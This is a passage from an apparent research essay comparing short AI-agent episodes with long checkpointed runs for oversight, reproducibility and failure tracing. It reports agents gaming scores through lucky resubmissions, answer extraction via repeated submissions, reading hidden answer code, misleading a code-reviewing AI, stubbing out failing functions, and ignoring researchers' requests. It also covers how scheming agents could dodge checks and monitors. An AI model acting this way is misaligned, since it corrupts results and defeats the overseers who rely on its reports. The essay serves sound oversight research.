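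Checking more often may also make each check worse. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that people who have to approve things constantly get tired and start approving out of habit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) makes a similar point about requests that come too often or under time pressure. If so, adding checkpoints takes more of the supervisor's time, and each check catches fewer errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they work. That supports checking during a run, but it also means that reviewing a tidy output at the end of each episode may not be enough.

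Another assumption in the models is that a mistake ruins the work that follows. This is true of some research errors, such as collecting only false statements about geography. But if the assistant mislabels one graph, someone can correct it in a minute at the end. Two participants in the first study by Zhou and colleagues chose to fix a document themselves because the errors were minor. Early checks save little when mistakes are this easy to fix later, as in a hundred measurements that don't depend on one another.

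None of these calculations allow for problems found later in work that a supervisor has already approved. She can approve the list of statements on the first day and realise that it is too narrow only when the switching-off test gives a strange result. The team then has to go back past several approved checkpoints.

Redoing work doesn't necessarily fix it. The simple model assumes that each new attempt has the same independent chance of success, but an AI that has misunderstood what a control experiment is for may make the same mistake every time, so the supervisor has to explain what is wrong. Zhou's model includes the time this explanation takes, but the agent's chance of getting the step right stays the same unless someone updates it.

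### Checkpoints inside a long run

In the simple formula, n is the number of steps between checks, and the effort per sound step is the same whether or not the AI starts afresh after each check. If 98% of steps are right, a 100-step run checked about every 13 steps takes 1.80 units of effort per sound step, the same as separate 13-step episodes, provided that the AI repeats only the failed stretch. Separate episodes could well take more effort because of the extra set-up. If reloading the data and instructions adds two units to every attempt, the minimum rises to 1.99 units per sound step.

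The long run looks better still if the AI keeps the sound work before its first error. Suppose examining a step takes as much effort as doing it, and explaining a correction takes none. A 100-step run with one check at the end then takes 2.77 units of effort per sound step, instead of 7.92. Checking every 20 steps lowers this to 1.76, which is less than the 2.22 for checking every five steps under the same assumptions. Most of the five-step cap's apparent advantage over the long run came from assuming that one error spoils all hundred steps.

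The participants in Zhou's experiment were also checking an agent that continued the same task after each check. The 13.54% saving is therefore evidence for putting checkpoints inside a run, and a team could get that saving without restricting its AI to short episodes. A fair estimate of how much productivity short episodes give back should compare them with a long run that has sensible checkpoints, as well as with one that nobody checks until the end.

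Checkpoints inside a run can also be more flexible. *Agent-Native Applications* describes checks that people plan in advance, checks that an agent requests when it is unsure, and checks started by the software that coordinates the agents. The team could therefore check more often during difficult work and less often during routine work. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for a check, and a scheming agent may avoid asking.

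*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends choosing checkpoints according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and requiring fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. Requiring fewer approvals fits the simple model, in which a lower error rate makes longer gaps between checks worthwhile, but it works less well as a defence against scheming, since a scheming AI would also build up a good record. Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue for checks before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message or making a payment. A later check may reveal the error too late to prevent the harm.

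Published designs often leave the timing of checks vague. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents and found that only six clearly showed where a check came before a consequential action, while another 40 showed it partially. The sample wasn't representative, and developers may use controls they haven't described, but the benefits of checkpoints depend on putting them in the right places.

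An unfinished run may also be harder to check than a completed episode. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) points out that the evidence about an agent's decisions in a long task is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files, so it is hard for people to know which decisions need checking. Someone has to collect that evidence at each checkpoint, whereas a short episode has to end in an output that a person can inspect. After the check, the agent in a long run also continues with everything in its memory, including assumptions it never wrote down and the supervisor never saw.

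## Are short outputs easier to reproduce and to trace to a cause?

Assumptions that an agent never wrote down also make its work harder to repeat and its errors harder to trace to a cause. A short episode should contain fewer of them, because someone has to state its inputs. But much of this benefit comes from keeping good records, which is also possible during a long run.

### What it takes to run the work again

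To repeat a piece of AI work, a colleague needs the instructions and data, the model version, the settings that control its randomness, the tools and code, and the context, meaning all the text the model received at each step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected most of this for 220 failed runs of three agent systems. They kept the full input and output of every step, the result of each tool call, and a working copy of each system. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists other things that can change a result, including how long the software waits for a tool and how often it retries.

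An agent usually rereads its whole conversation before each step, so step 150 of a run can depend on anything in the 149 steps before it. Storage is no reason to prefer short episodes if the software only ever adds to the conversation, because one copy of the full conversation is enough to rebuild what the agent saw at any step. For a 200-step run that adds a page per step, that copy is 200 pages. Saving a separate copy at every step would take 20,100 pages, compared with 1,100 pages plus the handovers for twenty ten-step episodes.

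When a conversation grows too long for the model to read, the agent condenses its context by replacing older material with a summary. After that, even a full log of the conversation isn't enough to show a colleague what the agent had in its context at a given point. The colleague would also need every summary and the point at which it replaced the original. Results can also be lost. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) found that, unless told otherwise, agents ran experiments, kept the results only in their context, and lost them when the software condensed or cleared it.

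Zimmer and colleagues dealt with this by requiring their agents to write up every experiment, including failures, with its goal, method, changed files and results, and to save the code each time. After its context is cleared, an agent rereads the report, its list of open questions and the code history. One agent working under these rules ran for over twenty hours and documented more than 40 experiments on ways of training language models. Each experiment left a record much like a short episode's, but no person read it before the next experiment began. The agent could also still rely on something it had left out of the report. With short episodes, the next agent wouldn't have that information, so the omission is more likely to be noticed.

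### The same output or the same finding

Rerunning a model from a complete record rarely produces the same text twice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve set-ups of coding agents on 500 programming tasks, ten times each. Some used a setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next word, but their results still varied because computers round and group their calculations differently from run to run. Each set-up's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs.

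Results on individual tasks were much less stable. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. The models were weaker than today's best, and the most capable of them was more consistent, solving 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt and 49.1% on all five.

Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then used different strategies, so short episodes will vary too. But a colleague can repeat one episode without having to reproduce the earlier ones. Suppose each of twenty episodes has an independent 95% chance of giving the same finding when repeated. A repeat of the whole sequence then has only a 36% chance of matching at every stage. Repeating each episode from its recorded inputs would confirm nineteen on average and show which ones did not reproduce.

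However, repeating an episode is a weaker test than testing its finding. Anyone who repeats the sixth episode of the interpretability study from a list that covers only geography will get the same misleading ranking. Testing the finding requires a new list. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) has agents attempt this harder kind of test on 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, without giving them the new data they need.

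For most research, a repeat only needs to reach the same finding. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) found that when a system that looks up documents before answering was asked the same question repeatedly, its answers differed in wording but were similar in meaning. Numerical findings can need many repeats. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point improvement in an agent's benchmark score takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and a one-point improvement about 36. If a research result were equally noisy, 36 repeats would take 18 hours of agent time for a half-hour episode and 576 hours for a 16-hour run.

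### How well agents reproduce published research

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on reproducing one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. When the code, data and trained model were available, the best agent succeeded on 41%. When the agent had to train the model itself, the best rate was 27%, and when it had to write the code, 15%. This pattern fits the idea that a fuller record makes work easier to repeat, though papers with and without code may differ in other ways, and the test did not include the most capable current models.

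The best agent still failed on most of the papers that had a full record. The agents' most common error, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. By contrast, Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have almost solved CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun released code from papers already known to be reproducible. Saving the working code and set-up would make repeating the work more like CORE-Bench, whether it was done in a short episode or a long run.

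Other fields show a similar gap between getting parts right and getting everything right. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has 93 reproduction tasks across 12 research areas. The best agent earned 59% of the available partial credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the results. In astrophysics, the best models of 2025 scored just above 20% on *ReplicationBench* (2025). In all these tests, agents tried to redo research published by people. The tests don't show how often anyone could reproduce an AI agent's own findings, or whether the length of its run would matter.

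### Finding the step that failed

When a repeat gives a different result, or the original result turns out to be wrong, the team has to find the cause. It may want to know which step failed, which agent or instruction was responsible, and whether the cause was a mistake, metric gaming (raising a score without doing the work it was meant to measure) or intent.

A standard way to find a faulty step is binary search. If one fault spoils a run of 200 recorded steps, a checker first tests the state of the work after step 100. If the work is sound at that point, the fault is in the last 100 steps; otherwise, it is in the first 100. Each further test halves the remaining steps, so finding the faulty one takes at most eight tests.

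Short episodes make a faulty step easier to trace because each episode leaves a saved starting point and an output to test. A long run has these only if the team keeps copies along the way. Splitting a 200-step run into twenty episodes of ten steps doesn't reduce the number of tests, since it takes up to five tests to find the episode and another four to find the step.

The tests must also be reliable. If each is right 90% of the time, all eight will be right only 43% of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 80%, provided the errors are independent, but takes up to 24 test runs. Halving assumes that the work stays visibly wrong after the fault. If a later step hides the problem, a test may pass and send the search to the wrong half.

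In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested halving with a language model that read the log without rerunning any steps. They collected 1,140 failed agent runs, averaging 156 steps, in which people had marked the step that introduced the decisive error. The model found that step in 3.4% of runs by halving and in 7.6% when given the whole log at once. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their own collection, with 12.9% for halving and 28.1% for the whole log. This may be partly because an early mistake becomes recognisable only after reading later steps. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent planning a trip recorded a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. A later check corrected a different budget error but left the hotel price unchanged.

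Chen and colleagues let an agent choose the steps that seemed likely to have caused a failure, then rerun the system from those points to see what would have happened otherwise. This slightly raised its accuracy at identifying the exact step, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### Does a longer log hide the fault?

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs averaging 22 steps, tests how well a method can identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. Zhang and colleagues tried five existing methods on Who&When and on LongRCA, a collection of longer runs, using the same language model for both. The methods found the exact step in 30–36% of the Who&When runs but only 3–13% of the LongRCA runs. Their new method reached 24.1% on LongRCA, and about 30% on a sample of 200 runs when used with more capable models.

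This is weaker evidence for short episodes than it looks, because the two collections also contain different tasks and divide the work into steps differently. Within LongRCA, all the methods did best on the shortest runs, but accuracy did not fall steadily as the runs got longer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method kept relatively strong accuracy across six groups of log lengths. Longer logs probably make faults harder to find, but these studies can't show by how much.

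People also find the task difficult. When two of Zhang's annotators independently examined the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that the poor results reported for language models are largely due to the benchmarks' limits.

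The cause assigned to a failure can also depend on how "cause" is defined. Zhang and colleagues looked for the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired, whereas Chen and colleagues looked for the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent makes an error and the agent checking its work lets it through, the checker is at fault under Chen's definition. In short episodes, the supervisor who approved the output would often be at fault under that definition.

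Some higher scores come from tests with planted errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then introducing a fault. The benchmark includes only runs that the planted fault turned from success into failure, so the cause is known (*ReCast*, 2026). In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three language models on 311 of these runs, and each found the exact step in 56–59% of them. But a simple program that examined the words of each step separately found it in every run, so planting the faults had left detectable traces in the text. On another benchmark, a similar program found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones.

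A supervisor may not need the exact step. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that reads the log one step at a time found the exact step in 22–27% of Who&When runs, depending on the model, but came within three steps in about 60%. That would often be enough to identify the right ten-step episode, which she could then read in full.

### Which agent or instruction was responsible

Failures are easier to trace when the record includes more than the agents' outputs. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the system description from the record, leaving only the outputs, their method identified the right agent in 54% of runs, down from 66%, and the right step in 17%, down from 30%. They also judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, which records only outputs, couldn't be reliably explained from the log.

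Sometimes an agent makes an error because it followed its instructions. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an outdated instruction file that lets an agent handle invoices under $50,000 normally, although company policy sets the limit at $25,000. As a result, the agent sends a $45,000 invoice to the wrong department. Blaming the agent would leave the faulty file in place. In a short episode, the instruction should be among the stated inputs, but in a long run the agent may have read it hours earlier.

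AI can already help with the broader question of whether the agent or the task was at fault. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a model that could run code and tests agreed with human judges nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task.

Tracing results to their causes matters for good results too. Zimmer's rules allow an agent to change only one thing per experiment. During the twenty-hour run, the agent found that one change to the training method improved the result by about 3%, another by about 2%, and both together by about 5%. If it had tested only the two together, even a short experiment would not have shown how much each contributed.

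### Mistake, metric gaming or intent

In another of Zimmer's experiments, an agent changed the number of samples used in an evaluation to "speed up evaluation", and the change also improved its score. A supervisor can see from a record exactly what changed and still not know whether the agent was taking an honest shortcut or gaming the metric.

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described the same difficulty on a larger scale in case studies from August 2026. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on one task, usually for about 16 hours, and made a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. A central system scored the submissions using data or tests that the agents didn't have, and posted the scores on a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's work. To find out what an agent was doing, the researchers copied its conversation partway through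 the run and questioned the copy. Another model then rated how closely the agent's goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

One task was to teach a model groups of associated concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could supply a missing one. The score rose steadily, and the human researcher thought the run had gone well. The questioning showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising directly for the held-out score. Another had concluded that the score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row so that one might score well by chance. The researcher had missed all of this, though it didn't spoil the run as a whole.

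In another task, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, that would survive further training. They reached the top score almost at once, then invented harder tests and found a method that worked. Arcadia called this by far its most successful run and suggested that the agents did better research because they no longer had a score to improve.

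It was still hard to confirm what the AI assistants had done, because their writing had become increasingly difficult to follow. One title began "Held-out data point: meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". Arcadia's researchers saw this drift in all their long runs. Reading the assistants' work regularly between short episodes might limit it, but the researchers didn't test this.

The last task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community. Language models judged the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents had realised that the judges' scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text, hoping for a higher one. When the researchers stepped in and asked for good science, the agents kept trying to maximise the score, as originally instructed.

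In a repeat of this task, one agent restarted with an empty context, then stopped resubmitting rivals' work and began collecting data from an online forum to analyse. This is some evidence that an agent's accumulated context can keep it gaming a metric, and that clearing the context can stop this. But this was only one agent, and it went back to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place on the leaderboard. Short episodes scored the same way might not reduce gaming much.

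Questioning an agent can't establish whether it intended to deceive anyone. Arcadia's researchers acknowledge that a model can lie in its answers, and a scheming AI would have a strong reason to. They also suspect that asking agents to argue for a fixed conclusion made gaming more likely in the blog-post task.

### Repeated long runs behaved alike

When Arcadia repeated the backdoor task with one fewer agent, the new group also found that the score had reached its limit, built harder tests and tried strategies equivalent to the first group's. This is some evidence against the claim that long runs are hard to reproduce.

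The researchers changed much more when they repeated the blog-post task. They used a different Claude model and a different number of agents, let the run last 16 hours instead of six, and did not intervene. The agents again chased lucky scores. In both runs they also examined the same piece of evaluation software, worked out how much of its code Claude had written, and made that their main evidence, although nobody had suggested the idea to them.

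These results are compatible with the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, because agents can follow the same broad strategy while taking different steps and succeeding on some attempts but not others. Arcadia repeated only two tasks and judged similarity mainly by reading what the agents did, but the results are still evidence against assuming that a long run will take a completely different course each time.

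The repeated blog-post run mostly reproduced the gaming, so behaviour can be reproducible without being a reliable finding. But the repeat did help narrow down the cause. The gaming continued despite changes to the model, run length and number of agents, so it more likely came from the task and its scoring. The researchers learned this by comparing whole runs, which they couldn't have done from the record of one short episode.

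### Causes that no single record contains

Splitting the work into short episodes can also make a cause harder to see. A near-duplicate submission looks like a sensible repeat on its own, and only a reader who sees ten in a row would recognise an attempt to get a lucky score. If each came from a separate episode, a supervisor might approve all ten.

Honest mistakes can be spread across episodes in the same way. Suppose that in the second episode of the interpretability study, the assistant sorts the false statements by topic, which does no harm if the team uses them all. In the seventh, a new assistant saves time by using only the first hundred, which would be reasonable if the list were in random order. Together, the two decisions leave the study with only statements about geography. This is a joining error, a mistake in how sound parts fit together. Halving would lead the team to the seventh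 episode, where the sample first goes wrong, but the record of that episode may not mention that the list was sorted. To find the cause, someone has to read the records of both episodes together.

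## Can a long run be checked by its final result instead?

A test of the finished interpretability study could catch the geography mistake without anyone reading the episode records. The team would collect new false statements about medicine, history and law, switch off the ten components, and count how often the model still agrees. If those components respond only to place names, the model will agree about as often as before, and the team will know that the finding is wrong but not why.

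Defenders of long runs can argue from this more generally that when a good test of the final result exists, nobody has to read the steps that led to it, so the number of steps doesn't matter. The earlier formula, in which checking time grows as N^k, applies to a person reading through the steps. With a test, k is close to zero because a person takes about as long to run it after a week's work as after an hour's, and splitting the work into twenty pieces means running twenty tests instead of one.

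The pieces of a long task may not have tests of their own. Half of a translated program usually won't run, and the first half of a proof doesn't establish the theorem. A supervisor who has to approve such a piece can only read it, whereas she could test the whole result if she waited.

### Which research has a final test

Checking only the final result works best in mathematics. If an AI writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. The proof may run to thousands of lines, but a person needs to read only the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions.

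Software often comes with a test suite, a set of checks that run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A suite covers only the cases that somebody thought of, so a faulty program can pass every test. Much of machine learning relies on held-out metrics, scores computed on data or tests that the AI has not been given.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attempts to measure how well AI does research, and most of them use tasks that a program can score. One has agents enter 75 data-science competitions, for example. Such scores don't measure how well an agent chooses which hypotheses to test, decides what evidence would settle a question, or recognises that an approach has failed and starts again. In the interpretability study, the team can test whether switching off the components stops the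 agreement, but not whether the model "knows" that a statement is false.

Tests also take time to build. If a test takes 80 hours to build and saves nine hours of reading per result, it saves time overall after nine results. A laboratory comparing hundreds of training methods would soon reach that point, but a team doing a single two-week study would not.

### Research scored on hidden data

Anthropic has published two studies in which agents did safety research with a score of this kind. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), is the 800-hour run on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, in which the agents far outscored two human researchers. The weak model labelled pairs of chatbot replies by which one people would prefer, and the strong model had to learn from those labels, some of which were wrong. The nine agents had five days.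 They never had the correct labels, and sent their predictions to a separate server that returned only a score. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents to try to reduce ten faults in language models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

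For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

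For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had not known about. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost all the faults in simulated conversations in which another AI invented new situations. The faults didn't disappear, though. In two comparisons on giving in to users, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

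The best agent method also beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because those researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in their scores had a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would be about 2.6 points too high on average.

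The April results held up less well on other data and models. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked only on the mathematics. When the researchers used one of the leading methods to train Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's own judgements, and note that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the data and models they started with.

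In the August study, the agents worked in something close to short episodes. Each attempt began in a fresh session with a file of earlier methods and scores, and ended in a written description, a program and a result. No person read one attempt before the next began, but the agents did not need to keep days of work in their context to succeed. But Wen and colleagues found during development that agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than when they could decide what to do next.

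### A test suite that carried the checking

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026, its creator used Claude agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that up to 64 agents at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000. He estimates the work would have taken three engineers a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so his account is not independent.

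Bun's existing tests were in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the new version. They make more than a million individual checks, and the new version passed all of them before Sumner adopted it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, considers these tests crucial to the project because they defined what the new version had to do. The translation added over a million lines of code. Reading them at 500 lines an hour would have taken one person over 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

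The parts of the program would have been hard to test separately. When the agents finished the first draft, none of it worked, and sorting out the dependencies between the parts revealed about 16,000 errors. A reviewer approving each of the 1,448 files before the agents continued could only have compared it with the original by eye.

Sumner still did a lot of checking. He tried the method on three files first, monitored the agents' outputs for most of the 11 days, and read much of the new code beside the old. Other Claude agents reviewed every change, and he checked that they were catching real mistakes. He also confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had switched them off. He had some reason to worry, because early on, when he asked for code without errors, agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject long excuses for workarounds,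 and the problem stopped within hours.

The tests missed at least 19 new faults. One came from a temporary value that an agent left in the code. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded that limit. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19, and a stable version came out by late August. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' software on Bun, found that a memory leak in the old version did not recur in the new one.

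Few research projects have a test this good. Bun's developers had worked on the program for five years, and they could run the old version on almost any input to see what the new one should do. Researchers asking a new question have no old version to compare with.

### How agents game a test

Agents in the April study found ways to score well that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they did not need the weak model's labels. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which worked. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept those that scored best by chance.

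One way the agents gamed the score without seeing the answers was to change a single prediction and resubmit the full set. If the score rose, the new answer was right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about, but with unlimited submissions, an agent could recover the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions in about 1,001 attempts. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

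Testing on harder or slightly different questions didn't expose all the gaming, because some of the shortcuts worked there too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

The August study had stronger defences. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, a second AI read their code before they could run it, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden data. Afterwards, an AI monitor searched the records and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a higher score, as agents did in Arcadia Impact's runs. Others copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or tried to mislead the AI that approved their code. One rerun reached the top three for its fault by luck, but none of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported.

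However, the monitor was the same model as the agents, and nobody knows how much it missed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, whereas a scheming AI would be.

Cheating can make a model's score almost meaningless. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

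The time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 version of the tests would take a person eight hours or more, so losing a few changes the estimate a lot.

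METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. All three come from the same attempts, and choosing between them requires finding out how the model reached its answers, so the test no longer replaces examining the run.

### What people still had to check

Final tests move some of the human work earlier. Researchers in the August study inspected about 25 questions and 25 of a model's answers by hand before admitting each benchmark. With at least four benchmarks for each of ten faults, that comes to roughly 2,000 items. They could then score 1,601 methods without reading each one. They also found that when agents worked towards a single benchmark, the results did not carry over to other tests, so several good benchmarks were necessary.

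Even so, a method could damage a model and still pass the check. The reported methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They passed because the check used too few questions to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the check could rule out a collapse but not show that the models were as capable as before.

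People also have to understand a method if they want to build on it. The August agents had to describe each method in a short paper before training the model, and another AI compared the paper with the code. In the April study, understanding and verifying the agents' methods took Wen and colleagues far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Carlsmith's view that recognising good work can be much easier than producing it. However, Wen and colleagues expect the methods to become harder to understand and verify if agents aim only at a score and have no reason to keep their methods understandable.

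### Research that someone has to read

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research tasks that have no final score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to Claude Opus 4.8 agents. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables is given unfamiliar data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate computing resources for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result.

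The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers with code to reproduce every result. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Both reviewers still rejected the papers, scoring one paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6.

They objected mainly to the reasoning and the choice of evidence. In the study of tabular data, the agent tried a few ways of detecting a change from the model's internal activity. When these failed, it concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Repeating the experiments would not have exposed the mistake, because the results were real but didn't support the conclusion.

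Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant metric gaming, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. It isn't clear that AI reviewers could replace experts, because the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, and nobody tested whether it would have accepted a good paper.

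A person reading along might have caught the problem early. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected all six of its ideas within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and never seriously returned to them. David Africa, the other reviewer, noticed from a progress report that the agent's ideas were becoming narrower and less interesting. But the researchers didn't test whether advice at that stage would have rescued either paper. A checkpoint inside the long run would also have given an expert the same opportunity as a short episode.

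Two papers are a small sample, and both reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Each reviewer had also already answered the question in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, and saw most of the same failures. Agents might do better on less open-ended questions or with newer models, but someone would still have to judge the answers. The team studied only two papers partly because it needed experts who could spend days on a review.

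### When a test can replace reading

Short episodes therefore make checking only a little easier where a final test is hard to game, and much easier where people have to read the work to judge it. A person can run such a test on a week's work as quickly as on an hour's, so stopping the agent every half hour mostly adds interruptions. When people have to read the work, each page the agent adds takes more of their time, and a bad decision on the first day can waste the rest of the week. The size of the advantage depends on how much easier short outputs are to read, which the code-review evidence leaves uncertain.

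A test is harder to game if the agent can't reach the answers, gets few chances to learn from its score, and has to do well on several different measures. Someone should also check the result on new data that wasn't used to choose it. A high score alone is weak evidence that a test is sound, because an agent that successfully games the test also scores high.

Many projects need both kinds of checking. The interpretability team could let an assistant spend days searching for components, then test its final choice on new false statements from many subjects. The team would still have to read the assistant's argument that the model "knows" those statements are false, and a short output would make that easier.

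## If every part has been checked, is the whole reliable?

If short outputs are easier to read, the supervisor should miss fewer mistakes in each one. Whether the finished study is then more reliable depends on how many parts it has, whether they fit together, and whether the mistakes she misses have a common cause.

### Counting the errors that survive

Suppose a study has 20 steps, each step is wrong with probability 0.1, and errors at different steps are independent. If checking catches a share d of the errors, the chance that at least one undetected error remains is:

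1 − (1 − 0.1 × (1 − d))^20

With no checking, the chance that a study contains an error is 88%. If someone reads the whole study at the end and catches half of the errors, the chance that any remain is 64%. Even if someone checks each of the 20 steps separately and catches 90% of the errors, the chance is still 18%.

Short episodes can also produce joining errors, which no check of a single part can catch. A 10% chance of a joining error raises the 18% to 26%. If the long run has no joining errors, short episodes remain more reliable until their chance of one reaches about 56%.

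That margin is wide because the example assumes that separate checks catch so much more. Half is a realistic figure for the reader of the whole, judging by the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. But nobody has shown that checking research in small pieces would raise the figure to 90%, and the lead shrinks quickly if it doesn't:

| Errors caught by separate checks | Chance of an undetected error, with no joining errors | Chance of a joining error that cancels the lead |
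|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 56% |
| 70% | 46% | 34% |
| 60% | 56% | 19% |

The supervisor could also do both, checking each step and then reading the finished study. If that reading catches half of the remaining errors, including joining errors, the 26% falls to 14%. But the short episodes were supposed to spare her from reading the whole study.

### How often sound parts fail to fit

Nobody seems to have measured how common joining errors are in research, but there is some evidence from programming. In an example from Muku (2026), *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, one agent changes a program to store invoice amounts in cents instead of dollars. Another agent, working from the old version, writes code that adds the amounts up. Each piece of code works as intended, and the two merge without any warning, but the total is wrong. With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined program failed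 in all 15 trials when the agents worked without coordination. It worked in all 15 when a planning tool told the second agent about this one change in advance. However, Muku tested only a single scenario and also built the tool.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of cases. They wrote pairs of programming requests that affect the same code. In some pairs, the obvious solutions clash, so someone has to design a version that satisfies both requests. In others, the two pieces of code have to agree on something they share, such as a data format. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied them in 62% of the clashing pairs and 86% of the others. Two agents working at the same time, each unaware of the other, satisfied both requests in 16% and 57%, respectively.

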